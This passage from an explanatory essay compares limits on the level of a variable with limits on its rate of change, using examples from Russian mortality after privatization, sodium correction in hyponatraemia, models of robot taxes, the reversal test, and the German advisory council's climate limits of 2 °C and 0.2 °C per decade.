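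Interviewers then went door to door and asked nearly 14,000 people about their parents, siblings and partners, including when any had died and how much they drank. Among the men in the main analysis, 10.6 per cent of those in fast towns died between 1992 and 1998, compared with 9.3 per cent in slow towns. After adjusting for age, education, occupation, drinking, smoking and other factors, the researchers found mortality was 13 per cent higher in fast towns, with a margin of error from 1 to 26 per cent. The estimate for women was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out chance.

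Two checks make this more convincing than the national comparison. Mortality did not differ between the two groups of towns from 1985 to 1991, before privatization, or among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s living elsewhere. If families in the fast towns had simply been less healthy, it should have differed in both cases. Adjusting for drinking may make the estimate too low, since losing a job can kill people by leading them to drink.

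The study has weaknesses. Interviewees had to remember events from over 20 years earlier, and it covered only ten pairs of towns. Stuckler, King and McKee co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work. It didn't require the slow towns to end up with as much private ownership as the fast ones, so the comparison may partly be between more and less privatization. The gap in mortality was as large in 1999–2006 as in 1992–1998. If the transition had caused all the harm, one would expect the gap to shrink, unless the transition did permanent damage to people's health or to the towns.

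In *Mass privatization and mortality in small and medium sized industrial towns*, Irdam, Azarova and colleagues added towns in Belarus, which never carried out mass privatization and escaped Russia's sharp rise in deaths. That comparison is weak evidence about speed, because Belarus also kept much more of the old system. In *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis*, Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues looked instead at the loss of industrial jobs in 52 Hungarian and 514 Russian towns. These losses were associated with higher male mortality in both countries. Hungary lost more of its industrial jobs than Russia did, but its social and economic policies seem to have offset some of the damage. In Polanyi's terms, Hungary may have adjusted faster than Russia, even though it changed no more slowly.

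The crisis in Russia would have exceeded either kind of limit on the death rate. Premature deaths among men rose by an average of 190 per 100,000 a year, nearly four times the cap of 50 per 100,000 (0.5 per 1,000) used for the death rate in the earlier example. But Russian officials couldn't have responded by keeping everything as it was, because central planning had already broken down. They would have had to choose what to slow down or whom to support, and researchers still disagree about how much privatization, cheaper alcohol and the collapse of industry each contributed to the deaths.

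## What a slow pace costs

A rate limit also delays changes that everyone wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country of 10 million people could cut its death rate from 8 per 1,000 to 4 in one year, but a rule spreads the fall evenly over twenty years. In the first year the rate is 7.8 instead of 4, so 38,000 people die whom the faster change would have saved. The number of extra deaths falls by 2,000 each year until the rate reaches 4, for a total of 380,000.

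If the death rate could fall by D in one year but a cap limits the fall to r a year, the delay causes D(D/r − 1)/2 extra deaths per 1,000 people. The cap therefore does the most harm when medicine could lower the death rate the most. Under a cap of 0.2, delaying a fall from 8 to 6 causes 90,000 extra deaths, less than a quarter as many as delaying a fall from 8 to 4.

A level limit of 7 to 9 causes fewer deaths than the rate limit at first, because it allows the rate to fall to 7 immediately. After that it causes 30,000 deaths every year. The two limits have caused the same total number of deaths after nine years, and from then on the total is lower under the rate limit.

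The rate limit does worse than the level limit when the variable is already at a bad level. Suppose an epidemic raises the death rate from 8 to 12 in one year, and an AI system develops a vaccine that could end the epidemic in the next. The rate limit couldn't stop the virus, but with a cap of 0.5 a year, it stretches the death rate's return to 8 over eight years. About 140,000 more people die than would in a one-year recovery. The level limit would at least require the death rate to return to 9 as soon as possible.

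A delay can still be justified if a fast change would kill more people than a slow one. Doctors have argued for decades about whether this is true of treating low blood sodium.

### Raising blood sodium slowly

Healthy blood contains roughly 135 to 145 millimoles of sodium per litre (mmol/L). Doctors call a lower level *hyponatraemia* and usually consider it severe below 120. Water then moves from the blood into the brain's cells, which swell, and the patient may have seizures, fall into a coma or die.

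*Overcorrection of severe hyponatremia, osmotic demyelination syndrome, and mortality*, a Brazilian study, explains why raising low sodium quickly can also be dangerous. Brain cells adapt to low sodium by getting rid of some of their own dissolved substances so that they take in less water, and they need time to reverse this. If sodium rises too quickly, water leaves the adapted cells and they shrink. In some patients this leads to *osmotic demyelination syndrome*, which destroys the insulation around nerve fibres and can cause paralysis. This is a transition harm, because normal sodium is healthy and the damage comes only from reaching it too fast.

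Guidelines therefore limit how fast blood sodium should rise. According to NEJM Journal Watch, American and European guidelines allow at most 10 to 12 mmol/L in any 24 hours and 18 in any 48, based on low-quality evidence. Austria's kidney specialists, in *Consensus recommendations on the diagnosis and treatment of hyponatremia* (2024), allow only 8 in any 24 hours. At that rate, a patient at 110 needs about three days to reach 135. Because the limits apply to *any* 24 hours, a doctor can't use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

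The Austrian recommendations also allow faster correction when low sodium is the more urgent danger. For patients with severe symptoms, they advise raising sodium by 4 to 6 mmol/L within an hour, which roughly halves the pressure in the skull. A rise of 6 mmol/L in the first hour leaves only 2 mmol/L of the daily limit for the rest of the day.

### Whether the limit saves lives

Osmotic demyelination is rare. *Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome in Patients Hospitalized with Hyponatremia*, by MacMillan, Shin and colleagues (2023), found it in only 12 patients, or 0.05 per cent, seven of whom had not had a rapid correction. As Mohoney points out in a summary for hospital doctors, many of the patients had fairly mild hyponatraemia, which probably lowered the figure. The risk is higher in severe cases. *Rate of Sodium Correction and Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome in Severe Hyponatremia*, by See,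 Chang and colleagues (2024), reported 29 cases among 6,032 patients, or about 0.5 per cent.

Several studies have found that patients whose sodium rises slowly die more often. *Severe Hyponatremia Correction, Mortality, and Central Pontine Myelinolysis* (NEJM Evidence, 2023) followed 3,274 patients who arrived with sodium below 120 mmol/L. Compared with patients whose sodium rose by 6 to 10 mmol/L a day, those with a slower rise were more likely to die in hospital and those with a faster rise were less likely to. Seven patients developed demyelination, including five whose sodium had risen by no more than 8 mmol/L a day.

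*Correction Rates and Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized Adults With Severe Hyponatremia* (2025) combined 16 such studies, with 11,811 patients. Rapid correction, at least 8 to 10 mmol/L a day, was associated with 32 fewer in-hospital deaths per 1,000 patients than slow correction, and 221 fewer than very slow correction. In a later study of 13,988 patients at 21 American hospitals, death or delayed neurological harm within 90 days was 9 percentage points less common with correction above 12 mmol/L a day than with correction below 8 mmol/L a day. The researchers want guideline writers to re-examine the limits, according to HealthDay's *Risk for Poor Outcomes Lower With Faster Sodium Correction in Severe Hyponatremia* (2026).

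If slow correction causes even a small part of the deaths associated with it, the limit does more harm than good. Demyelination affects about 5 in 1,000 patients with severe hyponatremia. Even if fast correction caused every case, and each case was as bad as a death, preventing them all would be worth 5 lives per 1,000 patients. In their summary of the evidence, Mark, Alavi and Reed (2025) put 30-day mortality 6 to 13 percentage points higher with slow correction than with rapid correction, or 60 to 130 more deaths per 1,000. If slowness caused just a tenth of the smaller figure, the limit would cause 6 deaths per 1,000, which is more than the 5 it could prevent.

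Adherence to the limit probably doesn't fully explain why demyelination is rare. Many doctors don't follow the limit, or can't because sodium sometimes rises faster than they intend. In the study of 3,274 patients, about 1,080 had a rise of more than 10 a day, and at most two of them developed demyelination. Speed probably still matters somewhat. In a Swedish study of 7,600 patients that NEJM Journal Watch describes, about half had a rise of more than 8 a day, and that half included six of the seven cases. If speed made no difference, at least six of the seven cases would fall in that half about one time in sixteen.

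All the mortality figures are observational, which is a serious weakness. Nobody assigned patients to fast or slow correction at random, and the illness that keeps sodium low may also be what kills the patient. Suppose that, whatever the speed of correction, 5 per cent of patients with an easily treated cause die, and 30 per cent of those with heart or liver failure. If easy cases make up 80 per cent of the fast group and 30 per cent of the slow group, then death rates are 10 per cent in the fast group and 22.5 per cent in the slow group, a gap of 12.5 points even though speed has no effect. Patients who die within hours also have little time for their sodium to rise.

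Researchers adjust for the illnesses that hospitals record, but *Faster correction of severe hyponatremia reduces death and neurologic events* (Wong and Dowling, 2026) cautions that patients can still differ in how sick they are. Some of the differences in outcome are also suspiciously large. In the Brazilian study, 16.4 per cent of patients whose correction exceeded the limit died, against 32.4 per cent of the others, and exceeding the limit is unlikely to have halved mortality by itself.

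*A Randomized Trial of Targeted Hyponatremia Correction in Hospitalized Patients* has since tested a related question by assigning 2,173 people at nine European centres to either routine care or a more determined effort to raise their sodium. ReachMD reports that sodium became normal in 60.4 per cent of the targeted group and 46.2 per cent of the routine-care group, but the share who died or returned to hospital within 30 days differed by 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. No patient in either group developed demyelination.

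The result makes it more plausible that low sodium is often a sign of serious illness rather than the cause of death. But it is weak evidence about how fast to correct severe cases, because only 6 per cent of the patients had severe hyponatraemia, according to NEJM Clinician. A trial that assigned patients with severe hyponatraemia to fast or slow correction would be much more informative. For now, the evidence is good enough to doubt the strictest limits but not to conclude that limits are useless. Gomes (2026), in *Hyponatremia and the risk of Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome*, asks whether it is time to review the limits.

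A limit like this may last so long on weak evidence partly because the harm from a slow correction is harder to recognise. When a patient becomes paralysed after a fast correction, everyone can see that the treatment caused it, but when a patient dies during a slow one, the disease seems to be the cause.

### Two economic models of slower automation

Economists have asked when a government should slow down automation and when it should stop slowing it. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy with routine jobs, which robots can take over, and non-routine jobs, which robots make more productive. People choose one kind of job when they start work and can't change later, so those who chose routine work long ago are stuck with falling wages as robots get cheaper.

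The government would like to send routine workers money, but it can see only what people earn, not their hours or what kind of job they have. Suppose it pays a supplement to anyone earning 800 a week. A routine worker earns that in 40 hours at 20 an hour, while an engineer on 40 an hour can earn it in 20 hours and collect the same supplement. If the supplement is larger, more engineers will be tempted to cut their hours. A tax on robots narrows the gap between the two wages, so engineers gain less by working less, and the government can give routine workers more.

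A small robot tax is worthwhile because, starting from no tax, the loss of output grows with the square of the tax, while the benefit grows in proportion to it.

In the version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model fitted to the United States, the best tax is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next, 0.6 per cent in the third, and zero after that. By then the workers who were stuck in routine work have retired. Younger people can still choose non-routine work, and a wide wage gap gives them a reason to. The tax raises welfare as much as a 0.21 per cent rise in everyone's consumption would. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2 per cent, and older non-routine workers lose about as much.

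When robots get cheaper much faster, the best tax starts slightly higher, at 5.7 per cent, but falls almost to zero by the second decade, because holding back very cheap robots wastes more output. A fixed limit on the pace of automation would instead hold it back for longer the faster the technology improved.

The plan also depends on a promise to stop taxing robots, which is hard to keep because at any later date, taxing them again could help whoever was then in routine work. If young people expect the government to do this, they have less reason to avoid routine jobs. A temporary tax can become permanent this way, through repeated extensions that each help somebody.

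Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on caring about inequality. In their model, workers who lose their jobs to machines can move to other occupations, but moving takes time, and some go through unemployment or retraining. Because their income is low now and will partly recover, these workers would like to borrow against their later income, but they can borrow only up to a limit. Firms ignore this when they decide how much to automate.

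Suppose automation lowers a displaced worker's income by 100 this year and raises it by 150 in ten years. At 3 per cent interest, 100 now is worth 134 in ten years, so the exchange looks good by the standard firms use. But a worker who can't borrow and has rent to pay might need 200 later to make up for losing 100 now. Automating more slowly leaves such workers with more income in the years when they have the least money.

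With numbers chosen to match the American economy, the best policy taxes automation at about 5 per cent at first, rising to 7 per cent over a decade and falling close to zero by year 25. This lengthens the half-life of the transition to automation from 16 years to 22. Displaced workers gain 0.80 per cent in consumption terms, other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent, for an overall gain of 0.20 per cent. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), an earlier working paper with the same title, put the overall gain at 4 per cent, so the size of the benefit depends on the details of the model.

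In both models, the government would have no reason to slow automation by taxing machines if it could identify routine workers and pay them directly, or lift displaced workers' borrowing limits. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that it would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 to help them as much as the tax does. Both models also assume that other work remains for people to move into. If AI systems could do most of that work too, waiting for people to retrain would be a poor reason to slow down, and a slowdown would need a different justification and end date.

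### Telling the destination from the journey

People who oppose a change don't always distinguish between disliking the outcome and disliking the transition. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to examine such objections. They were writing about medically safe ways to raise human intelligence, and suspected that many objections came from *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are.

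To apply the *reversal test*, we ask someone who thinks raising a variable would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they have to explain why the present value is better than the values on either side of it. Most variables can take many values, and few of these are better than both of their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Someone who can't give a reason may be favouring what is familiar.

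A level limit drawn around today's value raises the question of what is special about that value. There is a good answer for Ashby's limits on blood glucose, but not for a lower bound on the death rate. Supporters of a 55 to 65 per cent range for paid work would have to explain what is special about 60 per cent.

They might answer that moving is expensive. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer. In their example, few people doubt that the metric system is better, but the cost of switching the United States to it might still exceed the benefit. They add that people easily exaggerate such costs, because a society pays them once while the benefits can last indefinitely.

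For paid work, that answer supports a rate limit better than a level limit. Pensions, schools and rents have adjusted to 60 per cent employment, so a sudden move in either direction would hurt people. But if employment moved slowly to 50 per cent and stayed there, they would adjust to that level, and a sudden return to 60 would then hurt people. The present level is best only because people have arranged their lives around it, and given time they can arrange them around another. A permanent range of 55 to 65 per cent would need a different defence, such as an argument that people can't live well without jobs.

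Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*, which accounts for the disadvantages of the change itself. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will make everyone slightly less intelligent. A gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by the same amount, so people use it and stay as they were. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise unless somebody prevents it. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep intelligence at its current level. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison.

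The same test applies to paid work. Suppose a long war would raise the share of adults in paid jobs from 60 per cent to 80, but the country builds machines to do the extra work and the share stays at 60. When the war ends, the share will fall to 40 if the machines keep running. People who would scrap the machines to keep it at 60 may object to the lower level of employment itself. Bostrom and Ord don't vary the speed of the change, but the test can be extended to do so. People who would scrap the machines if the war work stopped in a month, but keep them if it wound down over twenty years, object only to how fast employment falls. A rate limit answers their objection, and generous unemployment pay might too.

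Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain a best value. If paid work fell from 60 per cent to 20, for example, someone could consistently oppose both levels and favour 45. The tests also can't settle what people should value, and two people who answer honestly may still want opposite things.

### Limits that differ by direction

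A rate limit can have one cap for falls, f, and another for rises, g:

−f ≤ xₜ − xₜ₋₁ ≤ g.

A limit only on rises in the death rate, with g at 0.5, would save the 380,000 lives in the first example and the 140,000 in the second.

But a fast move in a good direction can still be dangerous. Doctors treating hyponatraemia raise sodium towards its healthy level, and they have to do it slowly. A designer who capped only movements away from health would miss this danger. So setting a different limit for each direction requires judging both where the variable should go and what a fast move in each direction would do.

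People can get the second judgement wrong by assuming that the same limit applies to raising a variable and lowering it. Lee, Renjith and colleagues (2025) report in *Association Between Rate of Hypernatremia Correction and Mortality* that doctors often lower high sodium as cautiously as they raise low sodium, but think the data increasingly support going faster. *Relationship between Rate of Hypernatremia Correction and Outcomes in Hospitalized Patients* instead found lower mortality with slow correction among 37,913 patients. Both studies are observational, so neither settles how fast doctors should lower sodium.

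For paid work, even the first judgement is in dispute. A designer could try to avoid this dispute by capping only movements away from the starting value and allowing a fast return. People would then need to agree only that 60 per cent is acceptable, and they could undo a mistake quickly. But after a fall to 30 per cent over thirty years, a return to 60 within a year could be as disruptive as a sudden fall would have been. The designer would also be assuming that the starting value is worth returning to, which people have to justify under the reversal test.

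A limit that favours the wrong direction, or favours one by accident, can also move the variable a long way. Suppose outside events push the employment rate up or down by 2 percentage points each year with equal chance. With no cap, these changes mostly cancel. If a rule allows rises of 2 points but limits every fall to 1, and the rest of the fall doesn't happen later, employment rises by an average of half a point a year. Over forty years, it would typically rise from 60 per cent to about 80. If the two caps were swapped, it would typically fall to about 40.

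## Using both limits together, as in climate policy

A designer can limit both the level of a variable and its rate of change. In 1995, the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a group of scientists who advise the German government, proposed that the earth's average temperature should rise no more than 2 °C above its pre-industrial level and no faster than 0.2 °C per decade.

The earth could warm by 20 °C in a thousand years under the rate limit alone, and if only the level limit applied, the remaining 1.3 °C of warming could happen within a decade.

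### Where the two numbers came from

A 1990 report for the Stockholm Environment Institute, edited by Rijsberman and Swart, had already combined a maximum warming rate of 0.1 °C per decade with limits of 1 °C and 2 °C above pre-industrial temperature. Under Article 2 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments aim to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate, and to do so "within a time-frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally to climate change". The article also mentions food production and sustainable economic development. It covers both how far and how fast the climate may change, but gives no number for either.

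WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the first conference of the convention's members, gave the numbers. The council derived the limit on level from past climate. Today's ecosystems developed while the global average temperature stayed between about 10.4 °C, in the last ice age, and 16.1 °C, in the warm period before it. The council widened this range by half a degree at each end, which put the upper bound at 16.6 °C. The pre-industrial average was 14.6 °C, so this allowed 2 °C of warming, of which about 0.7 °C had already happened.

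The council inferred that levels above this upper bound were dangerous because they had no precedent in the period that produced today's ecosystems. Ashby's limits on blood glucose, by contrast, mark where an experimenter can observe harm.

The council based the rate limit mainly on economics. It assumed that society could bear climate costs of at most 5 per cent of world output a year, and pointed out that West Germany was transferring about 5 per cent of national output to East Germany each year. Most studies put the annual cost of a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1 to 2 per cent of output, and in the council's models a doubling meant warming of about 0.2 °C per decade. But the studies left out droughts, floods, storms and interactions with other environmental problems, so the council judged that warming at this rate might cost the full 5 per cent. It described the link between the rate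 of warming and its cost as an educated guess.

The ecological evidence supported a stricter limit. A commission of the German parliament had found that ecosystems would probably struggle with warming of more than 0.1 °C per decade. The council arrived at 0.2 °C per decade by assuming that ecosystems could cope with twice that rate.

The council also lowered the permitted rate close to the ceiling. It reasoned that further warming becomes harder to bear as the temperature approaches the limit, much as a patient with a high fever tolerates another degree less well than a healthy person does. For the last degree below the ceiling, the rule was

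maximum rate = 0.2 × √(2 − w),

where w is the warming so far in °C and the rate is in °C per decade. When w is 1, the formula gives the usual 0.2. At 1.75 it gives 0.1, and at 2 it gives zero.

### Working backwards from the limits

Climate modellers usually start with a scenario for emissions and calculate what it does to the climate. In 1999, Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, described how to do the reverse:

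1. People decide which outcomes they refuse to accept, and write each refusal as a limit on something measurable.
2. Modellers describe how emissions affect those measurements. In this case they used three equations. Emissions add carbon dioxide to the air, the ocean gradually absorbs much of it, and the temperature moves slowly towards a level that depends on how much is left.
3. They calculate which emission paths keep within every limit. A path doesn't qualify if it is inside the limits today but can't avoid crossing one later.
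4. Governments choose among the remaining paths on other grounds, such as cost or fairness.

Setting limits requires people to agree on what they won't tolerate, but not on how much money a species or a human life is worth, which they may never settle. Under a 2 °C limit, however, 1.99 °C counts as acceptable and 2.01 °C as unacceptable. Petschel-Held and colleagues concede that cost-benefit analysis could justify such a hard boundary only if damage rose extremely steeply there. They also warn that natural fluctuations can push a variable over its limit, so a limit should apply to something that fluctuates little, or to the probability of a bad outcome.

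They then calculated the largest amount of carbon that people could emit without breaking the council's limits. The solution is to reach the boundary as soon as possible and stay on it:

| Period | Limit that binds | Yearly emissions, in billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2010 | 0.2 °C per decade | Rise slowly to 8.5 |
| 2010 to about 2110 | The shrinking rate near the ceiling | Drop to 6.3 within a year, then fall to 0.8 |
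| After about 2110 | 2 °C of total warming | Rise to 2.9, then decline slowly |

The date of 2110 comes from the formula for the shrinking rate, which makes the last degree of warming take a hundred years. Emissions can rise again at the end because the ocean is still absorbing more carbon than people release.

In this model, the level limit alone determines how much carbon people can ever emit, and the rate limits affect only when they can emit it. The total was about 1,550 billion tonnes after 1995, less than half of the estimated 3,500 billion tonnes in fossil fuel resources. It allows for the carbon that the ocean would absorb over many centuries, so it isn't comparable with the much smaller carbon budgets that scientists now publish.

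The best path on paper is also absurd, because it begins by emitting 125 billion tonnes of carbon instantly, about sixteen years of emissions at the 1995 rate. The council estimated that warming was then only about 0.07 °C per decade, and the burst immediately raises it to the permitted 0.2 °C. The planner in the toy budget also went right to the limit when it gave hospitals exactly the minimum. An optimizer constrained only by limits will usually end up at those limits, so they have to mark states that people could live with for a long time.

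The path also cuts emissions by a quarter between 2010 and 2011, because a limit on how fast the temperature changes does not limit how fast the economy changes. Petschel-Held and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with only smooth paths. On the path the council recommended, emissions turn downwards over three years from 2000 and then fall by 0.91 per cent a year until 2155. This path still allows about 800 billion tonnes of emissions by 2195, or 93 per cent of the maximum.

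The council had also calculated that if emissions kept growing, the climate would reach the boundary in less than thirty years. People would then have to make emergency cuts of about 40 per cent within a few years. Over two centuries, this path would allow only 2 per cent more emissions than steady cuts that began almost at once.

Later studies also limited how fast emissions could fall. *Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches*, part of a 2001 assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes calculations in which emissions could fall by at most 4 per cent a year. The result is an *emissions corridor*, the range of emissions possible in each year without breaking any limit. Every point in the corridor lies on at least one permitted path, but not every path inside the corridor is permitted. If emissions followed the upper edge for a few decades, for example, they would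 then have to fall at the maximum rate for many decades. Letting emissions grow until 2010 made the corridor much narrower.

The same assessment describes *safe landing* studies, which used three pairs of limits, with warming measured from 1990:

| Setting | Level limit | Rate limit per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 °C | 0.10 °C |
| Medium | 1.5 °C | 0.15 °C |
| High | 2.0 °C | 0.20 °C |

In every pair of limits, the level limit is ten times the change allowed per decade. If the climate stayed within the rate limit, it would take at least a century to reach the level limit, so the level limit added no restriction before 2090. Two limits protect people better than one only if each rules out something the other allows during the period that matters.

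### What happened to the rate limit

*Targets for climate protection 1997* (Beese, Fraedrich and colleagues, 1997), the council's statement for the Kyoto climate conference, used the same two limits. By 2003 the council no longer gave them equal weight. *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century* (Graßl, Kokott and colleagues, 2003) calls 2 °C the primary limit and 0.2 °C per decade the secondary one.

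The council thought the evidence for the limit on the level of warming had become firmer since 1995, while little new evidence had appeared about the rate. Some of the evidence about the rate favoured a limit. In long records, global warming averaged over several decades had seldom exceeded 0.1 °C per decade, and plants and animals might have to migrate far faster than they did after the last ice age. But individual regions had warmed much faster than 0.2 °C per decade without apparent harm to their ecosystems. The council kept the rate limit as a precaution and urged governments to adopt both limits.

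In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set a limit on the level of warming but not on its rate. They undertook to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, as the German Environment Agency's *The 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement* (2025) recounts. Article 2 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which refers to allowing ecosystems time to adapt, remains in force but still doesn't specify a numerical limit on the rate.

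The climate is now warming faster than the council's limit. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the earth by 1.37 °C by 2025, and that this warming grew by 0.27 °C per decade between 2016 and 2025. That rate is about a third above the limit, although the low end of its uncertainty range (0.2 to 0.4 °C) equals the limit. However, the council meant its limit to apply to averages over several decades. From 1980 to 2020 the earth warmed by 0.76 °C, or 0.19 °C per decade, which is just within the limit.

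The result is clearer with the shrinking rate limit. Warming has reached 1.37 °C, which is 0.63 °C below the ceiling. At that distance, the council's formula allows warming of 0.2 × √0.63, or about 0.16 °C per decade. The actual rate is 1.7 times that.

None of these documents establishes why the rate limit dropped out of climate policy. The council's remark that the scientific basis was weaker comes closest to an explanation, but it doesn't show what persuaded the diplomats. Several other reasons seem plausible, though they are inferences rather than recorded motives.

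A limit on the level of warming is easier to turn into obligations than a limit on its rate, because only the level limit gives governments a fixed total of emissions. They can then argue over how to divide it. The Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC) project estimates that, from the start of 2026, people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before using up the budget for 1.5 °C, or about three years of current emissions.

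A rate is also harder to measure, because it depends on small year-to-year differences that fluctuate naturally. Limiting it can conflict with other things people value. Forster and colleagues attribute part of the recent speed of warming to weaker cooling from *aerosols*, tiny particles in the air that reflect sunlight. Many of these particles are pollution that harms people's health. WBGU had already noticed the conflict in 1995. A government that cleans the air quickly saves lives but temporarily speeds up warming, so a strict rate limit would give it a reason to clean the air slowly.

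Finally, a tight level limit reduces the need for a rate limit, since it also restricts the size of any sudden change. This argument works only if people keep to the level limit, which depends on the speed of change.

### Stopping distance

Warming can't stop at once, because power stations, vehicles and furnaces last for decades. The German Environment Agency considers it probably inevitable that average temperatures will keep rising until at least 2040. It concludes that people would have to halt the trend well before the long-term average reaches the 1.5 °C limit.

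Suppose a variable moves at speed v, and people can reduce that speed by at most a in each unit of time. It takes them v/a to bring the variable to a stop. During that time its average speed is half of v, so it travels a further

(v/2) × (v/a) = v²/(2a).

Because the speed is squared, doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

Suppose a country sets a floor of 45 per cent on the share of adults in paid work, and the share is 52 per cent and falling by 2 points a year. Firms have already ordered machines to replace workers and closed their training schemes, so the government can slow the fall by only 0.2 points a year each year. The share therefore keeps falling for ten years, by another 2²/(2 × 0.2) = 10 points, and ends at 42 per cent. The country is still 7 points above the floor today, but it can no longer avoid falling below it.

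To be able to stop in time, the speed at a distance D from the floor must be no more than √(2aD). With a = 0.2, that gives:

| Share in paid work | Distance to the floor | Fastest safe fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 1.4 points |
| 47.5% | 2.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 46% | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| 45% | 0 points | 0 points |

A level limit on a variable with inertia therefore requires a rate limit too, at least near the boundary, but not a constant cap on speed everywhere. Far from the floor, a fast fall doesn't keep the country from stopping in time, though it may do other harm, including tipping at a critical rate.

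Inertia also makes the response-time condition, r × τ < m, too optimistic. The condition assumes that the variable stops the moment a response takes effect. If it only begins to slow down at that moment, the condition becomes

r × τ + r²/(2a) < m.

In the earlier example, with a margin of 15 points, a cap of 1 point a year and a ten-year response, the share stopped at 50 per cent. With inertia of 0.2, it falls another 2.5 points and stops at 47.5 per cent, which is still safe. If the cap is 1.2 points a year, the simple condition gives a fall of 12 points, which appears to leave 3 to spare. Inertia adds another 3.6 points, making the full fall 15.6 points, so the share drops below 45 per cent.

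For the last degree of warming, the council's maximum rate of 0.2 × √D has the same form as a safe stopping speed, √(2aD), where D is the warming left before the limit and a is the maximum deceleration. The two are equal when a is 0.02 °C per decade, per decade. The council derived its formula from people's declining ability to adapt, not from inertia, but the formula also allows for inertia, because people who keep to it never need to slow the warming by more than 0.02 °C per decade in any decade.

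Warming has exceeded the rate limit, so it now has to slow more sharply to stay within the level limit. It is rising at 0.27 °C per decade, with 0.63 °C left before 2 °C. To stop at exactly 2 °C, the rate would have to fall by about 0.06 °C per decade every decade, starting at once, for about 47 years. If warming continues at its present rate for ten more years, the rate would then have to fall by about 0.10 °C per decade every decade. Only 0.13 °C remains before 1.5 °C, so to stop there, warming would have to slow steadily and end in less than ten years.

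Slowing down abruptly can itself be a transition harm. The council feared a 40 per cent cut in emissions, which would have put many people out of work. So *a* depends on how much disruption people will accept in order to stop, just as how hard a driver can brake depends on how much jolting the passengers will accept.

The safe speed must apply only to movement *towards* a boundary. The council's 1995 formula did this, allowing faster cooling as the temperature neared the upper limit. Petschel-Held and colleagues later simplified the formula by treating warming and cooling alike. Taken literally, their version would not allow any cooling once the temperature had reached the ceiling. This didn't affect their results because they were studying only warming. In a rule for employment, however, the same simplification would stop a country at the floor from moving away from it.

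### Choosing the bounds and changing them

People who combine the two limits still have to decide where to set each one. On the council's evidence, the ceiling would have been 1.5 °C if the council had not added half a degree to the historical range. It described this addition in 1995 as a deliberately generous margin, and in 2003 as an allowance for people's improved ability to adapt. The rate limit would have been 0.1 °C per decade without the assumption that nature could cope with twice the usual estimate. Both choices are defensible, but neither followed from a measurement. Petschel-Held and colleagues stress that setting the limits can't be a purely scientific task.

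Like a national employment figure, the global average can hide local harm. The council expected costs of 5 per cent of world output to fall much more heavily on places such as Bangladesh and small island states. Regional limits would help, but if there were too many, there might be no emission path that satisfies them all.

Temperature is in some ways an easy case for limiting both level and rate of change, because hardly anyone wants the earth to be several degrees warmer or colder. Adding a minimum level to a rate limit on paid work, however, would reopen the dispute about which outcomes are harmful.

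Someone also needs the power to change the limits. Legislatures and engineers often loosen a limit once they reach it, but governments tightened the temperature limit in Paris after vulnerable countries pressed for 1.5 °C.

The ceiling could easily ratchet upward, though. In the tolerable windows approach, the calculation may show that no emission path satisfies every limit. The IPCC assessment explains that decision-makers can then accept more climate change or agree to pay more for cutting emissions. Loosening a limit in this way is reasonable if the original limits were badly chosen. But delay also makes limits impossible to meet, so a government could repeatedly put off acting, find that no path is left, and raise the ceiling.

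The idea of a temporary overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5 °C and later falls back to that level, carries a similar risk. The German Environment Agency accepts it as compatible with the Paris Agreement, but wants any overshoot to be as small and short as possible. Nobody can guarantee that temperatures will come back down, and cooling the earth wouldn't bring back the people and species lost in the meantime.

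Combining the limits doesn't automatically prevent a ratchet either. In the council's formula, the permitted rate of warming depends on the distance to the ceiling. At 1.75 °C of warming, a ceiling of 2 °C allows 0.1 °C per decade. If governments raise the ceiling to 2.5 °C, the formula allows 0.17 °C per decade at the same temperature, so a single decision loosens both limits. A separate cap on the rate that doesn't change with the ceiling would at least give people time to reconsider.
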